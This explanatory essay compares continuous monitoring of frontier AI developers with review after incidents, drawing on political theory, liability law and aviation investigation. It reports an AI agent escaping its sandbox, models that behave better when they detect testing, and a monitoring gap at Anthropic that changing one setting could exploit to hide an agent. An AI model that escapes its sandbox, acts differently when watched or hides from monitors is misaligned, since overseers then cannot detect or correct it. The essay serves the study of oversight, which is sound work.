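# Public oversight of frontier AI developers: continuous monitoring or review after incidents

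## What is being overseen, by whom, and what sets a review going

Public oversight of frontier AI developers means that outsiders find out what the companies building the most capable AI systems are doing and hold them accountable for it. Governments, journalists, courts and private testing organisations all do some of this work. Most of what they would want to examine happens inside the companies. Some people who study the field want officials to monitor it continuously, while others think outsiders can wait to review it until something goes wrong.

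Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text, and the agent gets out of its closed test environment onto the open internet. Possibly nobody outside the company will learn of this. Even the company's own staff may notice something without understanding it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only with an audit in July. If staff do understand, the company may tell a regulator, because a law requires it to, or an evaluator with whom it has a contract. An employee may go to the press. The agent may also get into somebody else's systems, and the owner of those systems may discover the intrusion.

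### Inside a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the current limit of AI capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten such companies in the United States and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

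Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue for overseeing the company and not just its models. A law aimed at models must use some measurable property to decide which models it covers, usually the amount of computation used in training, and that property can stop reflecting how capable a model is. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the computation threshold in a California bill of the same year. Other risks, such as an employee sabotaging a system on which safety depends, are not tied to any one model.

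A model's life has roughly four stages. The first is training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, using writing that includes nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. The second stage is internal testing, in which staff and sometimes invited outsiders measure what the model can do and how it behaves. They usually test agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the agent should not be able to reach beyond. The company may then use the model in its own work, and may finally release it to customers or the public.

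The third stage, internal deployment, is the least familiar of these and matters most for oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for access and use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system may write code, analyse experiments or help to design its successor, often with fewer restraints than the version customers get. Developers use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. They can also give an internal system permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch a training run.

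In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems will always be used first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. This is partly a forecast based on commercial incentives. They acknowledge having little evidence, and quote the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, on how little is publicly known about internal deployments.

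Once a company releases a model, evidence about it accumulates whether or not the company wants it to, as users complain, researchers test the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with others. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment prompts none of this, so outsiders learn only what the company tells them, which is why so little is known. They also note that a regulator may have to show that a powerful system falls under its jurisdiction before it can demand documents about the system, but the facts it needs to show this are in those documents.

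Outsiders can see some of this, since employees talk and an agent that breaks into another firm's network leaves traces there, but they see only fragments, often late. The stages also don't follow each other as neatly as the list suggests. A developer can go on adjusting a system that its staff already use, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper note that a model may gradually go from an experiment to something the company depends on without being "deployed" on any particular day.

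### Who can call a company to account

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. In the case of the escaped agent, the company would have to tell a forum what happened and why the sandbox failed. The forum could press for better answers and decide whether the precautions had been good enough, and the decision could have consequences for the company.

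The last element, the possibility of consequences, is contested, but Bovens insists on it. In his view, it separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if nobody ever imposes the consequences. A company that posts a candid account of a failure on its website has been transparent, which is useful, but it has not yet accounted to anyone, because no one in particular had the right to question it. Rosenbacke and colleagues make much the same distinction between answerability and accountability when they say that a record of who decided what is decoration if it can't change anything.

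Bovens wrote about public bodies, mainly those of the European Union, but his forums also apply to private companies with some adjustment. Five are relevant here.

- **The public and the press** can expose and embarrass a company. They cannot make it hand over documents.
- **Legislatures** can call witnesses and change the law.
- **Agencies** can demand records and impose penalties, where a statute gives them the power.
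- **Courts** apply the most exact standards of all, but somebody has to bring them a case.
- **Private assessors**, such as Apollo Research or METR, another organisation that tests models, may see more of a company's inner workings than anyone else on this list, though so far largely by the company's consent.

An assessor can be useful without the power to correct what it finds. Bovens observes that audit offices and ombudsmen can usually expose mismanagement but not correct it, and that they work by reporting their findings to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister. An AI assessor needs a similar body to report to. *No One to Blame* (2026), which applies Bovens's scheme to AI, suggests from its interviews that the critical bottleneck is enforcing consequences after a problem has been diagnosed. It also finds that obstacles affect some forums more than others. Commercial secrecy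 keeps the general public out, but a body with powers to compel disclosure can still act.

Customers are sometimes proposed as a forum too. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses the case for "permissionless innovation", in which developers can deploy a system without anyone's permission and dissatisfied customers punish a bad one by going elsewhere. This mechanism provides little check on a model that has no customers, whatever its merits for products on sale.

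Accountability in Bovens's sense means that an actor accounts for what it has already done, although expecting to do so may make it more careful beforehand. Control is broader and includes orders and prohibitions issued in advance. Much of the argument about frontier AI is about whether accountability after the fact is enough, or whether someone outside the company must also be able to intervene before an incident.

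### What starts a review

Outsiders may review a frontier AI developer after an incident, when a model reaches a certain stage, or on a scheduled date. They may also monitor the developer continuously, without needing a trigger.

Incident-triggered review is an outside inquiry that begins only after someone notices harm, a breach or a near miss (a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not). This focuses effort on known problems, but a problem that nobody notices will not trigger a review.

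A milestone check happens at a particular stage of a model's development or use, most often public release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests also testing when a model overtakes the previous best during training, when a developer makes a significant change such as connecting the model to new tools, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is approaching a threshold of dangerous capability. Milestone checks have weaknesses that follow from Kwon and Casper's points about internal deployment. A check at release misses any system that is never released. Where the trigger is a "material" change, the company generally decides what counts as material, and a series of small changes may never qualify.

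A periodic audit is an outside check at fixed dates, which makes it possible to plan and to compare one year with the next. The drawback is that the system can change between audits. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that an assessor examines in January and the company adjusts daily throughout February. By March it may be substantially different, and no rule has obliged the company to say so. A known date also gives people time to tidy up beforehand. As a remedy, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss unannounced visits, which inspectors already use in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene.

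Continuous monitoring is a steady flow of non-public information from a developer to an outside overseer that does not depend on a particular event. It does not require an on-site inspector. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats continuousness as a matter of degree, from reports that accompany a particular event, such as a new product, through annual, quarterly and weekly reports to daily ones. Large American banks report to their supervisors at several of these frequencies. Supervisors supplement this light, constant reporting with occasional in-depth examinations of a single topic.

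The four triggers lie along a range, with no sharp boundaries between them. An annual audit with monthly reports in between, for example, is close to continuous monitoring. The triggers can also be combined. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues propose regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or important technical changes. Where it is feasible, the same events would prompt a targeted investigation within the standing arrangement. Continuous monitoring can therefore include incident review, and the disagreement is mainly about what outsiders should do when no incident has occurred.

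Charnock and colleagues point out that many triggers for a review are visible only inside the developer. If reviews start only after a triggering event, outsiders must often rely on the company to report it.

### How often, how much, and with what power

Monitoring a developer constantly, knowing what it is doing, and being able to stop it are separate things, though they are easy to confuse. An overseer can have one without the others.

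An overseer can monitor often and still have little access. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American securities firms, uses algorithms to screen reports of every transaction in the market. This monitoring is about as frequent as possible, but it works only because the data come in a standard form, and the essay on continuous supervision warns that it misses odd and unexpected things that a less structured inquiry might find. Apollo Research (2026) describes AI models that can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. An outsider who can only send such a model questions and read its answers could do so every day and still be misled. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues add interviews with staff, internal messages, incident logs and the developer's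 own safety assessments.

To stop a dangerous system, an overseer needs both information about it and the authority to act. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and independent evaluators can examine systems and give warnings but cannot stop them. Charnock and colleagues describe increasingly serious steps an assessor might take after a serious finding, from telling a senior employee, to going to the board, to alerting a government body. Government supervision combines access to information with authority. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it as giving officials strong powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it, which can mean offering informal advice, delaying a launch or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence.

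The word "monitoring" also causes confusion because it can refer to software that developers run on their own agents. This software checks the agents' actions and sometimes their written reasoning, and flags what looks harmful. It may run around the clock without anyone outside the company knowing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts on a system before or while it runs, from oversight, which belongs to governance or comes after the fact. A company's monitoring software can serve either purpose, since it may block an action or only alert an employee.

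Public oversight begins when an outsider can learn what a developer's monitoring software has flagged, or test whether the software works. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring. METR found that part of the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting was enough to hide an agent from it.

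### Three positions

The first position is that outsiders should investigate only after an incident, relying on what the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called "fire alarms" rather than "police patrols". The second is that government officials should supervise frontier developers continuously, with access to non-public information and discretion to act on it. The third is that oversight should rely on audits at fixed dates or on embedded assessors, who are independent evaluators working inside a developer with access to its systems, documents and staff.

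Supporters of continuous monitoring and supporters of review after incidents disagree about whether people outside the company would learn of a problem early enough to matter, whether public attention would then last long enough to change anything, and whether continuous monitoring prevents enough harm to be worth its cost.

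## The theory that occasional public attention is enough

People who think outsiders can wait for an incident before looking into a company can draw on about a century of political theory. This theory starts from the observation that citizens have little time for public affairs and legislators have not much more. Several writers concluded that people can still hold powerful organisations to account if they pay attention at the right moments. They were writing about voters, newspapers and the US Congress.

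### A public that steps in during a crisis

The American journalist Walter Lippmann came to doubt that newspapers could do what democracy seemed to require. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) noted that readers spend perhaps half an hour a day on a newspaper. Reporters can be exact about an event only if some institution has already recorded it. They can state a man's bankruptcy as fact when a county clerk has it on file, but they could explain why he failed in a hundred different ways. Lippmann compared the press to a searchlight that swings from one episode to another, and thought that nobody could govern a society by that light alone.

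Three years later, in *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) turned from the newspapers to their readers. Democratic theory seemed to require every citizen to hold an informed opinion on everything from subways in Brooklyn to the Manchurian Railway. Lippmann could not do this himself, even though he spent most of his working time on public affairs. Many people did not even vote. In the 1923 Chicago mayoral election, about 723,000 of the 1.4 million eligible people voted. Researchers interviewed thousands of those who had not, and about a quarter said they had no interest at all.

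Lippmann did not think education would cure this, because insiders and outsiders differ in position, not intelligence. An insider can see the facts and act on them, while an outsider can only support or oppose someone who can act. He wrote that the popular will "intervenes occasionally" rather than directing continuously.

The public takes a side in a dispute only after the parties, and then public officials, have failed to settle it. The parties try first because they know most about it. Lippmann compared public support for a law that is working well to a good bank's gold reserve, which people know is there and don't need to draw on.

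People who know so little about a dispute need simple tests for deciding which side to back. The test Lippmann found most useful was to see which side is least willing to submit its claims to an inquiry and accept the result. He had already given an example in *Public Opinion*. At an imaginary conference, the head of a steel company says that his men are well paid, and a union leader says they are exploited. A neutral chairman sets both descriptions aside, asks his experts for a table of wages, and rules that two groups of workers cannot live on what they earn. The company's head objects that higher wages would ruin him but refuses to open his books. The chairman then publishes the size of the wage shortfall and the fact that the company's head refused. A newspaper reader can draw a conclusion from that without knowing anything about steel. Lippmann admitted that the test cannot show the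 public which side to back when both accept an inquiry.

Lippmann's public is also late and easily distracted. He imagined it arriving in the middle of the third act and leaving before the last curtain. Anyone who wins with its help may therefore be in trouble later, like a man whom six policemen put on the chest of the boxer Jack Dempsey before going home to dinner. (Later writers called this rise and fall of public concern the issue-attention cycle, and the sudden harmful events that can start it focusing events.)

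A more serious limitation is that this public can help only after somebody else has objected. Lippmann wrote that public opinion does not challenge unaccountable power that has not provoked a crisis.

Lippmann wanted powerful organisations to keep records all the time, even when nothing had gone wrong. *The Phantom Public* describes the need for "uninterrupted publicity" as indisputable, although hardly any voter would read what the organisations published. Railways already published accounts, which only a few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' representatives read. In *Public Opinion* he asked for a "running audit" at the centres of management and for expert bureaus to serve decision-makers. The general public would judge only whether the procedure was fair and how things turned out. In this scheme the public looks only occasionally, but specialists look at the records continuously,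 so a crisis reaches everyone else in a form they can understand.

### Citizens who scan the headlines

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems*. He thought the public lacked community more than information, and that a democratic community could overcome its members' ignorance. Many academics have since treated Lippmann as an enemy of democracy, which Schudson (2008) considers a consistent misreading.

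Michael Schudson, a historian of the news media, had by then given a friendlier description of Lippmann's part-time citizen. He developed it in his book *The Good Citizen* and set out its main steps in a talk the same year, *Changing Concepts of Democracy* (Schudson 1998). He argued that the ideal of the well-informed citizen is fairly recent. A voter in colonial Virginia announced his choice aloud in front of the candidates, and his chosen candidate treated him to a glass of rum punch. In the middle of the nineteenth century, a party worker handed the voter a printed ballot and sometimes a dollar or two. Neither voter needed to know much about policy. Between about 1880 and 1910, reformers who disliked the parties introduced primaries, referendums and ballots that voters had to be able to read, and they expected people to study the issues. Turnout fell from 75–80 per cent in the late nineteenth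 century to below 50 per cent by the 1920s, and Schudson holds the reforms partly responsible.

Schudson proposed replacing the informed citizen with a "monitorial" one, who scans the news for signs of trouble and acts when necessary. A headline is often enough to alert them. He compares such citizens to parents beside a swimming pool, who look inactive but are ready to move if a child needs them. He also points out how much people rely on specialists in the rest of their lives. They buy pasteurised milk and trust the inspectors, and they let professionals fight fires but keep a smoke detector at home. He wanted democratic theory to allow for a similar division of labour, with experts and institutions standing between citizens and the government.

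Schudson also describes more ways for citizens to act than Lippmann did. Lippmann's citizens could vote, strike, boycott, praise or blame. Since the late 1930s, Americans have increasingly used the courts to challenge their government. The Supreme Court considered civil liberties or civil rights in 2 of its 160 opinions in 1935, and in 66 of 132 in 1989. A citizen who finds out about a wrong can now sue, or support a group that sues, without getting a majority of voters to care.

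The parents at the pool can see the children and keep an eye on the water the whole time, so they are doing a light form of continuous monitoring. Most citizens lack that direct view, and someone who scans headlines sees only what other people have discovered and chosen to publish. The monitorial citizen therefore depends heavily on the institutions that provide this information, and *The Monitorial Citizen in the "Democratic Recession"* (2017) asks how far Schudson's optimism can hold when people worry that those institutions are weakening.

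### Police patrols and fire alarms

Members of Congress, unlike ordinary citizens, are responsible for overseeing federal agencies, and for years political scientists accused them of neglecting that job. McCubbins and Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that these critics had been looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

An agency carrying out a law knows far more than Congress does about its own decisions, and it may depart from what the legislators wanted. McCubbins and Schwartz described two ways legislators can find out whether it has.

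In police-patrol oversight, legislators on their own initiative examine a sample of what an agency has done, for instance by reading its documents, holding hearings or commissioning studies. They hope to catch violations of the law's goals, and to discourage other violations by letting agencies see that they are checking.

In fire-alarm oversight, legislators write rules in advance that allow people affected by an agency's decisions to learn about them, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. A law may require a regulator to hold regular public hearings, or give people a right to sue. Legislators then wait for complaints. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, explains the difference with a citizen looking for problems in a large city. She can drive around the streets, or install alarms and wait for one to signal where the trouble is.

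McCubbins and Schwartz gave several reasons why a legislator would prefer alarms to patrols. One is that patrols waste effort and still miss most violations. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 100 of which go against what Congress intended, and a committee has time to examine 50. A random sample of 50 will contain half a violation on average, so the committee will spend almost all its time on decisions with nothing wrong and miss more than 99 of the 100 violations. If the people harmed by the violations complain, the committee can spend the same time on cases where somebody at least believes something has gone wrong.

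Oversight by alarm, through hearings, complaints and lawsuits, may take as much time and money in total as a patrol would, but citizens, interest groups, agencies and courts bear most of that burden. This leaves legislators more time for other work.

Members of Congress can also expect more credit for answering complaints than for patrols. A member who reviews a year of decisions and finds no problems has little to tell voters. A patrol may also turn up violations that no voter minds, and correcting them wins no votes. A member who fixes something constituents have complained about can expect some gratitude. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise describe committees answering fire alarms as a way of looking good to interest groups and constituents. Complaints can also help legislators decide what they meant by a law. Legislators often write vague goals into laws, and it may be hard to say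 whether an agency has violated them until somebody brings a concrete grievance.

McCubbins and Schwartz argue that what scholars had seen as legislators' neglect of oversight was "really a preference for one form of oversight", and that this preference was rational. They reason that a legislator who wants both to control an agency and to be re-elected will leave the monitoring to other people.

The theory explains why a sensible legislator might do very little visible oversight, but a lack of visible oversight does not show that the alarms are working. A legislature that has installed good alarms and hears nothing looks the same as one that has stopped caring. Telling them apart requires seeing what happens after somebody complains, and Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the rules and procedures through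 which Congress controls agencies.

Congress also patrols more than the theory might suggest. According to MacDonald and McGrath, its committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Legislators seem to use both patrols and alarms, so the success of congressional oversight is weak evidence that alarms alone could be enough.

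An arrangement that is efficient for legislators may also serve everyone else less well. Alarms direct attention to people who know that somebody has harmed them and have the means to complain. If a decision costs each of a million people a few dollars, or makes some of them ill many years later, few will complain, and a legislator will lose few votes by doing nothing.

### When an overseer can trust an alarm

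People who complain about an agency usually want something, and they may exaggerate or lie to get it, so a legislator who relies on alarms needs some way of knowing which to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, addressed this problem as part of a larger dispute over whether a legislature that delegates work to expert officials has in effect given up control. Some scholars assumed that officials would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators. Others pointed to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumed that it was enough. Lupia and McCubbins argued that control depends on whether legislators can learn from the people who inform them, which depends in turn on the informant's interests, the effort or expense of raising an alarm, and the penalty for lying.

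An informant who wants the same thing as the legislator has little reason to deceive. An informant with different aims can still be useful if the legislator knows what those aims are. If a trade association that normally defends an agency starts to complain about it, the complaint means more than the same complaint from a regular critic. Zaller cites Lupia's study of how Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about insurance. Voters who knew only which groups supported and opposed each measure told the measures apart nearly as well as voters who knew the details.

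Anybody can make a complaint that involves no expense or risk, but if complaining takes money or puts the informant's job at risk, the legislator can infer that the informant thinks the matter is serious. A penalty for lying works more directly because it applies only to false complaints.

Suppose a group would gain 10 from an investigation, whether or not its complaint is true, and would lose 2 by complaining. The overseer catches half of all false complaints, and a group caught lying loses another 20. An honest complaint is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the group, and a false one is worth 10 − 2 − (0.5 × 20) = −2 on average. The group will complain only when it has a real case, so the overseer can believe it. If the overseer instead catches only one false complaint in five, a false complaint is worth 10 − 2 − (0.2 × 20) = 4 on average. The group will then complain whether or not anything is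 wrong, and the overseer learns nothing from the complaint.

More generally, let *b* be the gain from an investigation, *c* the burden of complaining, *k* the penalty for lying and *q* the chance of catching a lie. Honest complaints are worth making if *b* is greater than *c*, and lies are not worth telling if *b* is less than *c* + *qk*. The alarm is informative only if both conditions hold. An overseer can discourage liars by raising *c*, for instance with heavy paperwork, but once *c* exceeds *b*, honest informants stay quiet too. Raising *k* or *q* avoids this problem so long as the overseer does not mistake honest informants for liars.

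The chance of catching a lie depends on whether somebody can check a complaint after it arrives. An overseer who relies on complaints therefore still needs investigators with access to records and enough expertise to understand them. A lack of complaints is good news only if the people who would have noticed a problem would also have reported it.

### Burglar alarms in the news

Zaller, a political scientist, applied the fire alarm idea to journalism. He argued that critics had been judging the American news media by a "Full News" standard, which dates from the reformers who opposed the political parties. Under this standard, the news should give citizens the basic information they need to form and update an opinion on every major issue. Zaller thought this was too much to expect of most people. He proposed that the popular news should instead work like a burglar alarm, with occasional, intense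 and entertaining coverage of a matter that needs attention, in so many places that few people could miss it. He chose a burglar alarm over a fire alarm because news stories are more often about catching a wrongdoer in the act, and because a fire alarm mainly alerts officials, whereas a burglar alarm is often meant to rouse ordinary people.

Zaller set three criteria for any standard of news quality. The news must give citizens the information they need to govern themselves, by which he chiefly meant holding officials to account at elections. The standard must be feasible, so it cannot demand more effort than citizens will make or more money than news organisations have. It must also have what he called critical potential, meaning people can use it to show where existing news falls short.

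Feasibility is the easiest requirement to satisfy, since audiences already like dramatic news. Zaller used an idea from the economist Anthony Downs to argue that alarms give citizens enough information. Parties, unions, businesses and campaign groups study complicated questions for their own reasons and then broadcast what they find. Citizens can use this "subsidised" information by picking sources that share their interests. A voter need not follow everything a member of Congress does, because the opposing party does so and will raise the alarm by mounting a serious challenge if it finds a weakness. Members of Congress who know this will behave better between elections.

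Zaller tested this against Douglas Arnold's data on local newspaper coverage of a sample of members of Congress. Of the 22 members who sought re-election, five lost or nearly lost, and the local papers ran an average of 81 articles on those contests. The other 17 races averaged about 18 articles. One paper, the *Chicago Sun-Times*, ran only 16 on a close race, and Zaller cites this as proof that coverage can fail his standard. He also had an assistant look up every complaint on which the House Ethics Committee had ruled since 1990. There were nine, and the local newspaper had covered all of them, usually heavily.

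Lance Bennett, whose criticism of the news Zaller had singled out as typical of the Full News standard, replied in the same journal. *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (Bennett, 2003) began with the complaint that journalists were already sounding alarms all the time, and that Zaller had therefore turned the worst habits of the news into an ideal. Zaller has a reasonable reply. He acknowledged that his standard was close to existing practice, and he wanted alarms about important matters and not too many of them. His standard would therefore rule out much of what Bennett disliked.

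False alarms are a harder problem for him. Bennett's example is the American "crime wave" of the early 1990s, when television reported more and more murders while the murder rate was falling. Politicians took up the subject, and states passed laws that sent large numbers of people to prison, some for relatively minor offences. A homeowner may be fined for repeated false burglar alarms, but news organisations face no such fine. They may lose part of their audience, but in the 1990s local newspapers and television stations made record profits while their audiences shrank, because advertisers would not pay extra to reach most of the people who left.

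Zaller answered that irresponsible reporting is a problem under any standard, and that the remedy is to educate reporters. This answer is weak if, as Bennett says, reporters already know better but give way to commercial pressure. By the reasoning of Lupia and McCubbins, Zaller needed a substantial penalty for irresponsible reporting. He could have added one without giving up his theory, because an alarm system with investigators can check alarms after they sound and correct the false ones.

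Bennett objected that Zaller had no provision for problems that set off no alarm, and had simply assumed that officials or campaigners would speak up whenever something went wrong. Bennett's example is the large majority of congressional seats that nobody seriously contests. Zaller took the lack of a challenger as a sign that the incumbent was doing well enough, but Bennett saw a possible failure of democracy that the incumbents, and many of the interest groups around them, had every reason not to mention.

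Bennett added that journalists tend to sound an alarm when officials are already fighting each other in public, and that coverage rises and falls with the conflict. Zaller's own earlier research on foreign policy crises had supported this. The press may not notice a problem if officials agree about it or if none of them knows about it.

Zaller cannot fully meet these two objections. His best evidence comes from elections, where a rival party wants the incumbent's job and so always has a reason to look for faults. Many powerful organisations have no such rival, or have one that cannot see inside them. His evidence on ethics has a further weakness, because he counted only complaints on which a congressional committee had already ruled. It shows that newspapers report a scandal once officials have taken it up, but not how many violations never reached the committee. Zaller conceded that more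 of Arnold's races might have been close if newspapers had covered them better.

Bennett suggested that the two standards depend on each other. Journalists who try to cover public affairs fully, even though they never succeed, find problems that nobody has complained about and recognise some false alarms. Zaller was closer to this view than the argument between them suggests. He still wanted the Full News standard for outlets with a specialist audience, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and he wanted reporters to look for small problems before they became big ones, which is a form of patrolling. His burglar alarm describes well how most people might learn about problems, but it depends on a smaller number of people looking for them.

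### What an alarm needs in order to work

Intermittent oversight can be strong, then, as long as someone outside the organisation can see the trouble and has a reason to report it, other people believe the report, and somebody can respond in time.

Each of these steps depends on the ones before it, so moderate weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have, the whole sequence succeeds about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Having several independent informants helps. If three people each have an even chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one notices it is seven in eight. This calculation requires them to be independent, and three journalists who all rely on the same press office are not much more likely to notice a problem than one.

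In McCubbins and Schwartz's account, people can usually see the trouble because it happens to them. A firm knows when an agency has refused it a licence, for example. An organisation's mistakes are harder for outsiders to see when there is no immediate victim, as in a near miss, or when the victims cannot trace the harm to its cause. Somebody then has to disclose the mistakes deliberately, which is why Lippmann wanted organisations to publish their records continuously even if few people would read them.

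People who see a problem may have no reason to report it. A rival party or someone with a claim for damages has a reason, but an employee may have more to lose than to gain by speaking up. When a harm is spread over many people, each may wait for another to complain. Legislators can change these incentives by protecting or rewarding informants, or by requiring organisations to report their own failures, as some rules on AI incidents do. A duty to report only gives an organisation a reason to disclose a failure if concealment carries a penalty and outsiders have some chance of discovering it.

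Whether people believe an informant's report depends on the informant's interests, whether anyone can check the claims, and how many false alarms people have already heard. Lippmann thought nothing would strain people's wisdom more than telling false crises from real ones, especially when crises come close together. An organisation that controls all the evidence can exploit this difficulty by dismissing a true report, and nobody outside will be able to contradict it.

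Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the alarm. A fire alarm is useful because most fires start small and because the fire brigade has engines and the right to enter a burning building. An overseer needs authority, staff and the willingness to use them. Hall and Miler found that scholars knew little about that willingness in Congress. An overseer also needs time. Legislators can correct many of an agency's errors years later, by compensating people or changing a rule, and the prospect of correction may make the agency more careful from the start. Later correction can do much less about permanent damage, so the response has to come between the first visible sign and the damage. If that interval is shorter than the time it takes to notice, report, check and act, the alarm will come too late to prevent the damage.

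## The case for review triggered by incidents

Supporters of incident-triggered review would leave a developer alone until something goes wrong, then find out exactly what happened, make the company pay for the harm and tell the rest of the industry what to fix. The review comes too late to prevent that accident, but it may help prevent the next one. Few people hold this position in a pure form. Most who lean towards it also want companies to report their failures, and some want society to prepare for harm in advance.

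### Why supporters would wait

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give one of the fullest arguments for emphasizing the response to incidents. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They borrow a scheme from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that divides approaches to risk into those used before harm (risk analysis and precaution) and those used after it (liability and resilience). Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because so many of its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to cope with harm and recover from it.

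Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to come from the people and systems that an attacker would have to get past, partly because a developer has limited information about how a model's output will be used. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the request does not show which. Training the model to refuse fraud will therefore either let some fraud through or block honest work. An email provider, by contrast, can see that the same message has gone to 10,000 strangers with a suspicious link in it.

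They are less enthusiastic about liability, since it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and the fear of lawsuits may hold back useful technology. They also ask governments to gather evidence through incident reporting and to protect whistleblowers, so they do not go as far as arguing that developers should be left unobserved.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a "resilience ecosystem" of organisations and individuals who can withstand disruption by AI and recover from it. They compare this ecosystem to the road design, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for general use.

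Altman and Pachocki have an obvious interest in a policy that lets OpenAI keep releasing products, but their comparison with cars is still worth examining. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal standards, and the regulator does much of its work later, by investigating defects and ordering recalls. This works because Americans have millions of crashes a year, most of them not fatal, so a defect can show up in the statistics while the damage is still limited. A frontier developer has far fewer failures to learn from, and its models change faster than cars do.

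Waiting for an incident also spares companies that have harmed nobody. Rules made in advance depend on guesses about which dangers are real. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that spring might have restricted a model that now looks feeble. This is a good reason to be careful with prohibitions, but a weaker reason not to question companies, particularly those that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system.

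The last argument is that companies will be more careful if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) analyzed when lawsuits can substitute for rules. Lawsuits work well when a company understands its own risks better than a regulator could, because a company that expects to pay will use what it knows to prevent harm. They are also cheap to administer, since courts act only after somebody is harmed. They work badly when a company could not afford to pay for the worst harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

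Frontier developers have all of these features, so Shavell's analysis gives reasons for both continuous monitoring and review after incidents. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $100 million a year, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that to remove the risk.

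In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts close this gap by adding punitive damages to smaller cases in which a company had also risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. If 100 smaller accidents happen for every disaster in the example, the developer can expect a smaller accident every ten years. An extra $9 billion in damages for each would supply the missing $900 million a year (0.1 × 9 billion). A court would need a credible estimate of those odds. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would rule out such an award after a minor accident unless the courts made an exception. If the smaller accident was a near miss that injured nobody, there may be no plaintiff.

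### How an accident investigation works

Aviation has the best-developed form of review after incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates civil aviation accidents but does not regulate the airlines.

Before an incident can trigger an investigation, the rules must define which events count. Federal rules define an aircraft accident as an occurrence, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. They also list incidents that an operator must report even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Because these events are specified in advance, an airline can decide whether to report one without estimating how close it came to a catastrophe.

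The operator must notify the NTSB immediately and keep the wreckage and recordings safe until investigators take them. Evidence can still be missing for mundane reasons. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it kept running after the landing until it had recorded over the emergency. Investigators also wanted to know who at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without its bolts, but Boeing had no record of the removal. Lippmann's demand that organisations keep records when nothing is wrong is useful here, because a duty to preserve evidence after an accident only covers records that already exist.

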